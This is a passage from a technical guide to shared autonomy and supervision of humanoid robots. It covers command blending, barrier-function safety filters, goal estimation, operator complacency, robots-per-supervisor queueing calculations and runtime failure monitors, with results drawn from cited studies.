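Setting λ by how closely the pilot's and software's commands agree makes the obstacle problem worse. If the software commands the robot to back away from an obstacle while the pilot pushes forward, the commands conflict and the pilot gets almost full control.

Blending the pilot's and the software's commands can cause a collision that neither command would have caused alone. If the pilot steers the hand to the left of a wine glass and the software steers it to the right, both routes are safe, but their average hits the glass. Guler and colleagues therefore apply the safety limit to the blended command, just before the robot carries it out.

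Ten people tested this by using virtual reality to pick up three cubes with a simulated arm in a cluttered space. Blending tended to increase collisions when the software ignored obstacles or only weighed closeness to them against other aims. Adding a hard limit reduced collisions, but there were fewest with the hard limit and no blending. Ten people are too few to establish these differences. Still, a site where collisions are the main concern should start with the limit and add blending only if its pilots need it.

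### Setting a hard limit

Engineers often build such a limit from a control barrier function, which measures how much room the robot has before it breaks a safety rule. For a hand near an object, the simplest version is:

h = distance to the object − safety margin

The software allows h to shrink by no more than a fixed fraction, γ (gamma), in each control step:

h at the next step ≥ (1 − γ) × h now

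The hand therefore has to slow down as it gets closer, and at h = 0 it can't move any closer. The software leaves a command unchanged if it already obeys the rule. Otherwise it sends the closest permitted command, so the hand can still slide sideways past the object.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, put a filter of this kind on a piloted Unitree G1. They used a margin of 5 centimetres, a γ of 0.35 and 50 steps a second, which limits the approach speed to 17.5 × h per second. A pilot who keeps pushing at 0.40 metres a second would get the following results:

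| Distance from the object | Fastest approach allowed | What happens to the pilot's command |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 1.75 m/s | Passes unchanged |
| 7 cm | 0.35 m/s | Slows slightly |
| 5.5 cm | 0.09 m/s | Slows to a crawl |
| 5 cm | 0 m/s | Stops |

The robot stood facing two electrical switches on a wall, with a rigid tool on its right wrist. Before piloting began, software used the head camera to build a simple 3D model of the scene. The pilot chose which switch to operate, and the software exempted that switch from the limits on the tool's movement so that the tool could touch it. In each of 12 rounds, the pilot tried to operate the chosen switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other one.

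The tool never operated the wrong switch. In 11 rounds the arm reached the limit, returned to its starting position and waited for the pilot to restart it. It overshot the margin by less than a millimetre. The pilot completed 10 of the 12 intended operations. Both failures came after a change of target, when the tool apparently couldn't reach the new switch.

In the remaining round, the tool moved past the edge of the modelled switch, and the arm froze because the software could no longer calculate a safe direction. The system had no time limit on a freeze, so the arm stayed still for 61 seconds, until the pilot ordered it back. The legs kept working during the freeze because a separate program was balancing the robot.

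The filter has gaps that matter more outside a laboratory. It covered only the tool, so the robot's elbow could still have hit something. It also used a fixed model of the scene, which would not include a person who walked up later. In a simulated version of the task, turning the panel by 5 degrees without updating the model made the robot miss the button. The real switches carried no current, so the trial did not test live electrical work.

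Other humanoid tests show how much a "hard" limit depends on its settings and surroundings. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that kept a piloted humanoid's hand off an obstacle, but it also reports three trials in which the modelled shapes of the hand and obstacle overlapped by up to 8 centimetres, and the result depended on one setting. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025), a pilot made a G1 reach into a cabinet with both arms, and the software had to relax some of its limits because the opening was tight.

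The four-legged robot had no unconditional limit either. Its software planned around a prediction of the joystick command, so an unexpected command could still take the robot too close to a post. Strict limits did not solve this in simulation. Inside the safety margin, the program found no permitted command in about 60% of steps and sent a forbidden one anyway. Liu, Hou and colleagues made the arm hold still in that situation. Anyone buying a safety filter should ask what the robot does when the software finds no permitted command.

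### Estimating the pilot's goal

Before software can complete a movement, it needs an estimate of what the pilot is reaching for. It can give each candidate object a probability and update it after every movement with Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the movement if that object were the goal

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the software then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

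Suppose the wine glass and the bowl each start with a 50% probability of being the pilot's target. The pilot moves the hand slightly to the left, which is four times as likely if they want the glass as if they want the bowl. The probability of the glass rises to 80%. A second movement like it raises the probability to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. If the pilot then changes their mind, it takes three equally clear movements towards the bowl to get back to 50%, and the software may still be pulling towards the glass during that time.

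The likelihoods come from a model of how people steer. Sambhus and colleagues used a common one that treats the operator as "noisily rational", meaning that the best command is the most likely but worse ones are possible. A command's likelihood is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost is higher for commands that serve the goal badly and β (beta) is the operator's assumed reliability. If a command has a cost one unit higher than the best one, it is about 2.7 times less likely at β = 1 and 20 times less likely at β = 3. If β were too high for a shaky pilot, the software would be overconfident because it would treat a stray movement as strong evidence.

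The robot already had its destination, so the software used the model to predict the operator's next command instead of the goal. It kept adjusting the model during the run, which cut the typical prediction error in simulation by up to 66%.

One way to use goal probabilities is to raise λ as the leading goal becomes more certain. Shervin Javdani, Srinivasa and Andrew Bagnell proposed another in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Their software estimates the remaining cost of reaching each candidate goal, weights it by that goal's probability, and picks the movement with the lowest expected total. This lets the software help before the pilot's goal is certain. If the glass and the bowl are both at the far end of the table, moving the hand forward helps whichever one the pilot wants.

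Newer systems learn to recognise goals from recordings. *SUBTA* (Liu, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 495 piloted demonstrations of building with wooden blocks. The model uses three seconds of hand and block positions to estimate what the pilot is building and what each hand is doing. It scored about 90 out of 100 for the structure and 81 for the hands, on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections. The rest of the system therefore has to handle routine errors in these estimates.

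### Completing a movement or taking over part of a task

Liu, Baskaran and colleagues used these estimates to help people pilot a two-armed robot. The pilot moves the robot's hand freely until it comes close to a block. The software then ignores the pilot's movements for a moment and drives the hand into position. The pilot presses a button to close the gripper and carries the block close to a surface, where the software lowers it into place. The headset also shows where the next block should go.

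Twelve people built structures in three modes:

| Measure | No help | Movement help only | Movement help and display of the next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 55.6% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Average position error | 3.3 cm | 2.1 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Average angle error | 4.9° | 2.4° | 1.9° |
| Average time | 84 s | 78 s | 79 s |

The evidence for the gain in accuracy is solid, but the gain in success could be due to chance. Ratings of mental demand fell from 6.2 to 3.4 out of 10. Most of the improvement came from the movement help, which works without information about what the pilot is building. Even with full help, success on the hardest structure rose only from 11% to 22%.

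Software can also correct movements without estimating a goal. In March 2026, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, added a small correction to each of the pilot's commands:

final command = pilot's command + correction

The team first recorded less than five minutes of real piloting for each task. In simulation, a stand-in pilot reused the most similar recorded commands while the correction software learned by trial and error to make them succeed. The team then used the software with real people piloting a single tabletop arm. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced pilots threaded a nut onto a bolt, with gaps of less than a millimetre between the parts.

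The assistance raised success rates across the tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and generally shortened the work. It also produced better training data. Sha and colleagues trained one policy on successful recordings made with assistance and another on the same number made without it. The policy trained on assisted recordings inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, while the other never did. Assistance may therefore prevent some of the flawed demonstrations that slowed learned policies in the Maniformer team's tests.

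Similar assistance can cover a humanoid's whole body. *Stiffness Copilot* (2026) describes a humanoid built by Rouxel and colleagues. While a person pilots it, a learned policy places its supporting contacts and keeps it steady.

In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) let software take over one arm of a two-armed robot for part of a task while the pilot kept control of the other. They split 30 people into three groups of ten. One group had no help, one got help according to the geometry of the task, and one got help when software detected signs of stress from the pilot's face, heartbeat and movements.

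Automatic control of an arm did not make the pilots' work easier at first. On the simplest task, picking up blocks, pilots rated their mental workload at an average of 4.3 out of 10 without help and about 6 in both assisted groups. On the hardest, placing test tubes in a rack, the group that received help when the system detected stress completed an average of 40% of the task, against 53% for people without help. The stress detector was only 26% accurate across seven emotional states. A button that lets the pilot ask for help would be simpler and probably more reliable.

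### How far the results apply to humanoids

Most of this evidence comes from tabletop arms, a simulated arm and a four-legged robot. The arithmetic of blending applies to any robot, as does the need to put the safety limit after the blend. People's reactions to unexpected help should also be similar with humanoids, because they depend mostly on the controls and the display. The success rates transfer much less well.

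Balance is the main difference between a humanoid and an arm bolted to a table. The bolted arm can stop in any position, but when a humanoid's arm stops suddenly, the rest of its body has to absorb the change. Sambhus and colleagues note that a legged robot may fall if it follows a command to step sideways when its legs are badly placed. On their robot, the blended command therefore set only the speed and turning rate, and faster programs worked out the forces and joint movements. On a humanoid, the whole-body controller would do this.

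Automatic assistance is also more useful for some tasks than others. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) found that it saved the most time when a home robot had to travel between rooms and align with distant objects. When the user had a close, clear view, manual control was sometimes just as fast.

### When the help gets in the way

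A wrong guess about the pilot's goal does the most damage when the pilot can't cancel it. The block-building system briefly freezes the pilot's control while it moves the robot's hand into position, and people gave it only middling ratings for control and ease of override. The system should show the estimated goal before acting on it and let the pilot cancel the help with an ordinary hand movement. The pilot should also make the final decision to act, as in Sha and colleagues' peg task, where the software centred the gripper above the peg but the pilot decided when to grasp.

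Site operators should test what happens when the pilot changes their mind. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a simple test in which pilots reach for one item on a desk, hear a signal partway and have to switch to another, while the robot records how far their commands differ from the software's. A system that keeps pulling towards the first item after the pilot switches isn't ready to work near fragile objects such as wine glasses.

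Pilots can also pull against the software when they don't know it has started helping. Liang and colleagues displayed pop-up messages, but people concentrating on the camera picture missed them, which led to minor struggles over the controls. This happened even though the handles moved with the robot's arm, giving pilots a physical cue. Notices need to appear where the pilot is looking, before the software moves anything. If a conflict still arises, the pilot's input should override the software's, except at a hard safety limit.

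The evidence on the pilot's sense of control is mixed. In the same study, people rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10 without help, 6.5 with help based on geometry and 7.4 with stress-triggered help, but each rating came from a separate group of only ten people. Guler and colleagues found that their participants were divided between those who preferred no help and those who preferred blending with a hard limit. Blending without the limit left people feeling less in control. Pilots should therefore be able to turn blending down or off, but the safety limit should stay on for everyone.

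Good help can also hide poor piloting. Sha and colleagues tested their correction software with several simulated pilots and measured how much of the nut-threading task each completed:

| Simulated pilot | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61% | 74% |
| Unsteady | 24% | 69% |

Assistance cut the expert's lead from 37 percentage points to 5, so a manager who saw only the assisted results could hardly tell the two pilots apart. Their difference in skill matters as soon as the assistance fails, as when the switch-operating arm froze and the pilot had to recover it. Assistance can also hold a good pilot back. On the peg task, it lowered the expert's progress from 99% to 93%.

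The remedy is to have pilots practise with the assistance turned off, and to test them that way regularly. The robot should also record the pilot's original command alongside the final one, which would help determine who is responsible for an accident. A pilot whose commands need constant correction may need more training. But managers should compare pilots only on the same task from the same position, because the filter on the switch-operating robot changed 8% of commands from one standing position and 27% from another closer to the wall.

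## Supervising robots that work on their own

Under supervised autonomy, nobody steers the robot for most of the working day, but the supervisor still has plenty to do. Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, later divided the supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. With humanoids, much of the teaching happens before delivery, when pilots record training data. The supervisor therefore follows a slightly different cycle of setting the task and its limits, checking the plan, monitoring, intervening and reviewing what happened.

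### The supervisor's cycle

When a robot clears the dinner table without a pilot, the supervisor sets the job and its limits. The job might be to carry the plates, the bowl and the wine glass to the counter. The limits might be that the robot must stay in the kitchen and dining room, and that its arms must stop if anyone comes within a metre. A limit is dependable only if separate software applies it to every command the robot's learned policy produces, because a policy told to "keep your distance" can still produce a movement that breaks the rule.

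Next, the software shows the order in which the robot will handle the objects and the route it will take. The supervisor looks for problems that the robot's cameras can't reveal, such as a guest who has left the table for a moment and still wants the wine. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this point because nothing has moved yet. But many learned policies turn images directly into movements, without producing a route to inspect. With these policies, the supervisor can check only the list of sub-tasks, and should watch the first attempt at each one closely.

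While the robot works, the supervisor compares what it is doing with what it should be doing. The smallest intervention that solves a problem usually takes the least time. Telling the robot to skip the wine glass takes a second, while piloting its hand to the counter could take a minute or more. Afterwards, the supervisor works out whether a bad instruction, a missing limit or the robot itself caused each problem. This review can also catch errors that nobody had noticed, such as a plate left too close to the edge of the counter.

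*MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes one operator going through much of this cycle with a team of four-legged and wheeled robots in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon. The operator marked points of interest on a shared map, and each robot chose the ones that suited its equipment. The operator could change the whole team's priorities, change one robot's current task, or drive a robot directly. Driving gave the most control over a robot but took continuous attention, which left less for the others.

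### What the supervisor's screen has to show

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a supervision screen for rescue robots in unusual detail. The robots move on tracks, wheels or legs, and none is a humanoid, but a humanoid's supervisor has to make most of the same decisions.

| What the screen shows | What it tells the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Operating mode | Whether software or a person is driving |
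| Health summary (OK, warning or error) | Whether a part of the robot needs checking |
| Battery and connection | Whether the robot can finish and whether commands will reach it |
| Two camera views, with frame rate and delay | What is happening, and how old the picture is |
| 3D model of the robot and its surroundings | What lies outside the camera views |
| Task list and planned path | What the robot will do next |
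| Result of the last action (successful, cancelled or failed) | Whether to let the robot go on |

The whole screen turns blue when the robot is working on its own and orange when a person is driving it. This helps to prevent mode errors, in which a person acts as if the robot were in a different mode. For example, a supervisor who thinks the software is still in charge may leave the robot idle, expecting it to act on its own. Fabian and von Stryk chose colours that colour-blind people can tell apart and avoided pop-up windows, which can cover what the operator is looking at. A notice slides in at the top of the screen when the robot starts a new action and changes colour when the action ends.

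The operator can pause or resume a mission, skip the current task, go back to the previous one, or stop and reset the mission. The robot can also send the operator questions, such as whether a shape it has detected is a person in need of rescue. The operator has to halt the mission before making a change that the mission software doesn't offer.

The screen also has an emergency stop button, but Fabian and von Stryk warn against relying on it in a critical situation because the command travels over the ordinary network and may not arrive. Their robots also have physical stop buttons that work independently of the screen. Anyone who supervises from another building therefore needs an emergency stop near the robot that doesn't depend on the network, and on a humanoid that stop must also account for the robot's balance.

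The supervisor's screen for a humanoid should also show what each hand is holding, how hot the motors are, and how close the nearest person is. A supervisor with several robots also needs an overview. The operator in the quarry had a shared map showing every robot's position, path and tasks. Nobody could follow ten sets of camera pictures, so the supervisor of a large fleet needs a list with the robots that most need attention at the top.

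### Why people miss the faults of reliable machines

A supervisor can miss a fault even with a good screen. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when the automation fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both badly. Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires skill, which fades when the machine does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

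The essay reported no experiment of its own, but later research supports much of it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In psychology, complacency means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies. In one of the main experiments in the review, a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the automation missed a fault, and the person was supposed to notice and fix it.

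People caught roughly a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed the same throughout, and roughly four-fifths when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore appeared when reliability was constant and people had to divide their attention between tasks, as a supervisor does when looking after several robots. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

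The automation in that experiment corrected at most 87.5% of the engine faults. At the 98% accuracy that Agility claims for Digit, errors would be much rarer, and people would probably find it even harder to stay alert for them.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how people perform after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car trip. Help from an expert system ranged from none, to advice they could accept or reject, to full automation. Then the system failed and they had to decide alone. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help. They still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant for the trip. The loss was smaller for people who had kept part of the decision-making.

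Every takeover includes the time a person needs to understand the situation. A robot's supervisor might see that it is holding a wine glass but take several seconds to realise that it has already been to the counter and is now carrying the glass back to the table.

### Keeping the supervisor alert

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. The harm was greatest when the automation chose actions, as a robot does under supervised autonomy, rather than only supplying information. Requiring the supervisor to approve every plan helps by keeping them involved. But it takes time on every job, and a person who has approved 200 good plans may stop reading new ones.

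Another option is to return the work to the person now and then. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy gave people back the job of watching the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, those people caught more of the automation's failures than people who had used the automation throughout. A supervisor could pilot the robot for a short part of each shift, which would also maintain the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. The experiment used a flight simulator, so the size of the benefit for robot supervisors is unknown.

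Managers can also plant faults. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines occasionally add the image of a fake weapon to the image of a real bag. A robot site could insert a recording of a failed grasp among the live feeds and note whether the supervisor reports it. This would keep the supervisor expecting faults and let the manager measure how many are detected. The recording must never hide a live robot's feed.

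Oberacker and colleagues recommend changing the workload itself. Software would sort the operator's open tasks by urgency, and a second person would do the precise piloting so that the main operator doesn't lose track of the other robots. Both recommendations are sensible, but they are lessons from the field test and have not yet been tested themselves.

The most drastic change is to let the robot work unwatched and call for help when it needs it. One person can then look after many robots. However, this avoids the vigilance problem only if the robot detects its own failures, because nobody is watching for the ones it misses.

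### How many robots one person can look after

Two averages determine the basic limit. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works before it needs a person, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends on it. If a robot works for nine minutes and needs help for one, it takes up one minute in every ten of the supervisor's time. Ten such robots would fill the supervisor's time completely:

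FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots one supervisor can look after. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah developed the measure in the early 2000s. Interaction time should include the time the supervisor needs to switch to a robot and understand its situation. If that adds 30 seconds to the minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.

The formula assumes perfect timing, with each robot needing help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real robots get stuck at random moments. Sometimes three stop at once, and at other times the supervisor has nothing to do. Engineers calculate the effect with a finite-source queue, a model originally used for mechanics who look after a fixed number of machines. It assumes that working and help times vary randomly around their averages and that the supervisor takes the robots in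 the order they stopped. The probability that n of the ten robots are stopped is:

P(n) ∝ 10! / (10 − n)! × (IT/NT)ⁿ

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With ten robots and IT/NT at 1/9, the model gives a 16.8% chance that no robot is stopped. The supervisor is busy the other 83.2% of the time and, at one minute per robot, helps 0.832 robots a minute. Each robot therefore gets help every 10 / 0.832 ≈ 12 minutes on average. It works for nine of those minutes, gets help for one and waits for two.

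The same calculation for other fleet sizes gives:

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help | Robots working | Robots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 minutes | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 64% | 1.0 minute | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 8.8 | 6.2 |

The stopped robots include the one the supervisor is helping. Going from 5 robots to 10 adds 3.2 working robots, but going from 10 to 15 adds only 1.3, because the other 3.7 join the queue. A site with these averages gains little from having more than about ten robots per supervisor, and staying nearer to five keeps waits short.

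Averages also don't show the longest waits. In the ten-robot fleet, about 22% of robots get help immediately, but roughly one in ten waits more than five minutes. Real waits could be longer, because the model assumes that each robot needs help independently of the others. A faulty software update or a change in the lighting could stop most of a fleet at the same time.

The formula also leaves out the time the operator spends watching the robots. In the quarry, the robots' autonomy ratio was 86%, so each needed a person for about 14% of its active time, which implies a fan-out of about seven. But with four robots, the operator was already busy for 78% of the 40-minute mission. The operator spent 31% of the mission piloting, 27% monitoring and 20% troubleshooting. Water damage had disabled a fifth robot, the one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark the targets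 by hand, which added to the monitoring.

Over half of the piloting time went to one robot with software and network problems. Another robot needed a pilot for only 0.1% of the mission. One unreliable robot can therefore take up the attention a manager had planned for several reliable ones. Oberacker and colleagues thought 78% was too high for longer missions, when the operator would need spare attention for failures. The ten-robot fleet in the queue example would keep a supervisor even busier.

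### Which jobs can wait two minutes

A robot can wait for help if it can reach a safe state by itself and nothing gets worse in the meantime. A robot that has failed to find a tote on a warehouse shelf can stand out of the way until somebody is free. The table-clearing robot can wait with empty hands, but if it is holding a half-full wine glass, it should put the glass down first. A robot holding a heavy crate at arm's length can't wait long because its motors heat up, and one tending a pan on a hot stove can't wait at all.

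Factory lines may also move too fast for a robot to wait for help. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a robot that had to load three metal parts for welding in each 84-second cycle. If that robot waited two minutes for help and then needed one minute of it, it would miss more than two cycles. A line like this needs someone close by with few other duties, or a stock of loaded parts to keep the next machines running.

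Blocked doorways and aisles are a less obvious danger. A robot that stops in a fire exit may be safe itself but still endanger other people. Managers should therefore set the acceptable wait for each job and place before choosing the number of robots. They should compare that limit with the longest waits, since one robot in ten will wait more than twice the average.

### Choosing which robot to help first

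When several robots are stopped, helping them in the order they stopped may not be the best use of a supervisor's time. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead gives every robot a priority score, which it updates continually. A supervisor who becomes free goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody else is helping. Robots with a score of zero get no help even if a supervisor is idle, which saves people's time. Each piloting session also has a minimum length, so that supervisors don't keep switching between robots.

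The version that worked best ranks the robots as follows:

1. Robots that can't continue, such as one that has fallen.
2. Robots whose software is uncertain. The method trains several versions of the learned policy on different parts of the data and compares their proposed actions. The more they disagree, the higher the uncertainty.
3. Robots at risk, meaning those that a separate model expects to fall or get stuck soon.

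The exception is a set period at the start, when the robots are still poor at the task. During this period, the method has supervisors leave fallen robots where they are and pilot others, which produces recordings that improve the fleet's shared policy.

Hoque and colleagues judged the ranking method by its "return on human effort", essentially the number of successful tasks divided by the time people spent helping. They simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors on three tasks, in which a humanoid walked, a four-legged robot walked, and a robot hand turned a cube. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives and had more successes on all three tasks. With the cube, however, the robots needed more resets than under other methods, probably because each reset gave a poorly trained robot another chance to drop it.

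The simulated supervisors were programs that never tired, had perfect information about every robot and switched between robots without delay. When two people helped four robot arms push cubes across a table, the method still did better, but only by a small margin. One reason is that people often choose at random between equally good moves, so the policy learns both and then appears uncertain even when either would work. The large gain in simulation is therefore a poor predictor of the gain in a warehouse.

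The order also suits training better than safety. It puts a robot that has already fallen ahead of one that is about to fall, even though the fallen robot may be harmless and the other may be next to a person. Where people are present, supervisors should deal with immediate danger first, then with robots that block a route or hold something they can't put down, and last with robots that have stopped safely. A robot near a person must still be able to stop without waiting for a supervisor.

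### Staffing ratios and intervention rates in practice

Humanoid makers publish very little on how often their robots need human intervention. Figure comes closest, defining an intervention as a time when "a human must pause or reset the robot". During its 2025 work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the company aimed for zero interventions per shift and for all three parts to be loaded correctly in more than 99% of cycles. It doesn't report how many interventions occurred or whether it met either target.

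Figure reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. At three parts per cycle, that is one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. The robot may have spent the extra time waiting for the line, stopped for repairs or getting help, but the totals don't show how much time went to each. At 150 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so the accuracy target would allow about two bad loads.

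The company's next report on the plant, *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), describes its newer robot picking parts and pulling a cart but gives no intervention rate or staffing ratio. Nexithon Technologies found that the other makers don't publish these figures either. Few companies have had reason yet to test having one person supervise many robots, because sites like GXO's Georgia warehouse have only three.

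Claims about what is possible are easier to find. An article in The Robot Report states that one person can supervise 50 or more robots by stepping in only when a robot meets something unusual. By the fan-out formula, each of 50 robots would have to work unaided for 49 minutes for every minute of help it needed, leaving the supervisor no spare time. If the robots needed help at random times, they would have to work unaided for even longer.

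Some shops in Japan use remotely assisted robots that are simpler than humanoids. These are arms that restock drinks in refrigerators, with a pilot as a fallback, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*. Their maker, Telexistence, has put them in more than 300 shops in Tokyo. Workers in Manila monitor them around the clock and put on a headset to recover a dropped can, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. A two-minute delay is usually acceptable for a can on the floor behind a refrigerator.

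The published figures for these robots are hard to reconcile. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots, which work on their own 96% of the time. If each robot needs a person for the other 4%, the fan-out (robots per operator) is 25, and 50 working robots would need two people's full attention. The 50 may be a peak that includes idle robots, or colleagues may share the piloting. The 4% could also be a share of tasks instead of time, since Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* describes it as how often the machines falter. All these figures come from one report by the news site Rest of World, so they don't confirm each other.

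Robotaxis have the best-documented ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. Not every car is on the road at once, so there are fewer than 43 cars in operation per person. About half of the staff are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The staff answer requests from the driving software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

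Waymo also reports over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The average ride needs less help than that, because those hours include time spent waiting for requests.

The rate of requests is secret. The office of US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff assist their cars, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. A supervisor who answers quickly while handling many machines can therefore introduce an error that the machine may not catch.

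A humanoid is likely to need more of a person's time than a robotaxi. A robotaxi's remote worker usually answers a question about the road while the car drives itself, but a humanoid that has dropped something may need a pilot to move its hands. In the construction study, pilots took an average of 72 seconds to move one tool. If every problem took that long, a humanoid would have to work unaided for about 50 minutes at a time to match Waymo's ratio of cars to remote workers, with no allowance for waiting.

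Nguyen and colleagues expect some factories to run hundreds of humanoids and list accountable human oversight among the unsolved problems. At Waymo's ratio, 300 robots would need seven supervisors on each shift. Oberacker and colleagues are aiming for two or three operators per ten robots in their next system, or 60 to 90 for 300 robots. A manager planning such a site can't yet get the right number of supervisors from a manufacturer, and would have to measure how long a few robots work unaided on the actual job and how long each intervention takes.

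## Detecting trouble and handing over control

An intervention can start in three ways: the supervisor notices a problem, a runtime monitor (software that watches the robot as it works) raises an alarm because failure looks likely, or the robot asks for help. While the robot clears the dinner table, the supervisor might see its fingers closing beside the stem of the wine glass. The monitor might raise an alarm because the robot has spent 20 seconds reaching for the same plate, or the robot might ask which of two glasses to take.

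No method of detecting trouble is enough on its own. Supervisors lose concentration when little goes wrong, monitors miss failures that resemble normal work, and a robot can ask for help only with the kinds of uncertainty its software measures.

### When people step in

People also differ in when they step in and how much it helps. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (January 2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The team then continued the simulation to see how much ground the robot covered.

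| Group | People | When they stepped in | Effect on ground covered | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 11 | Earliest | No detectable gain over leaving the robot alone | 7.0 |
| Intermediate | 11 | Later | Better than leaving it alone | 4.2 |
| Experienced | 5 | Later, close to the point of failure | Best | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced people gave the robot time to free itself, and when they stepped in, they pointed it away from the obstacle. In one tunnel, some novices and intermediates sent the robot into a passage that was too narrow. In another, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. Novices were also the most confident group, so a manager can't rely on new supervisors to know when they need advice.

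The evidence is thin because only five participants were experienced and only 19 of the 27 rated their confidence. The analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. In addition, a stuck robot in an empty tunnel does no harm, so waiting only loses time. If a humanoid were holding a glass near a child, it would be better to react early, as the novices did.

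A site can let anyone watching pause a robot early, if it can pause safely, and leave the correction to a trained pilot. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of two who look after twelve robots in this way. One person walks among the robots, resets the objects and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. The other stays in a headset and does all the piloting, a skill that can take weeks or months to learn. Software learns from the moments when the first person pressed the key and predicts when other robots need a takeover.

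Most people in the tunnel study said they would rather have the robot ask for help than have to spot the problem themselves. To ask for help, the robot needs a way to detect trouble.

### How runtime monitors work

A learned policy can fail without stopping. *SAFE* (2025) shows robots missing an object and then carrying on with the placing movement with an empty gripper. Monitors check for signs of such failures in four places.

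The simplest place to look for trouble is the robot's input. The monitor learns what camera images look like during successful runs and gives a high score to anything unfamiliar. But unfamiliar things are often harmless. A new tablecloth could set off an alarm even though the robot can still clear the table.

Other monitors also compare several proposed actions, but unlike *Fleet-DAgger*, they take them all from one policy. Many policies have a random element, so the same image can produce different movements. Disagreement between the proposals can mean that the policy has no reliable way of grasping the wine glass, or only that several ways would work. In the *SAFE* tests, generating ten proposals instead of one made two policies about 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, which is a serious drawback for a moving robot.

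A third type reads signals inside the policy. As the policy processes an image, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, and a small added program can learn which patterns go with failure. The *SAFE* tests found that failing runs produced similar patterns even when the tasks were different. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use the same signals to estimate how much of the task is left:

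alarm score = estimated share of the task left − expected share left

Suppose clearing the table usually takes 60 seconds. After 45 seconds, 25% of the job should be left. If the monitor estimates from its signals that 60% is left, the score is the difference, 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold. Training needs only successful runs, which are easy to collect. But a robot that has waited for a guest to pass would also fall behind schedule, so this monitor could raise a false alarm.

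The fourth type uses a second AI model to assess from video how the task is going. This model needs no access to the policy's inner workings, but it is large and slow.

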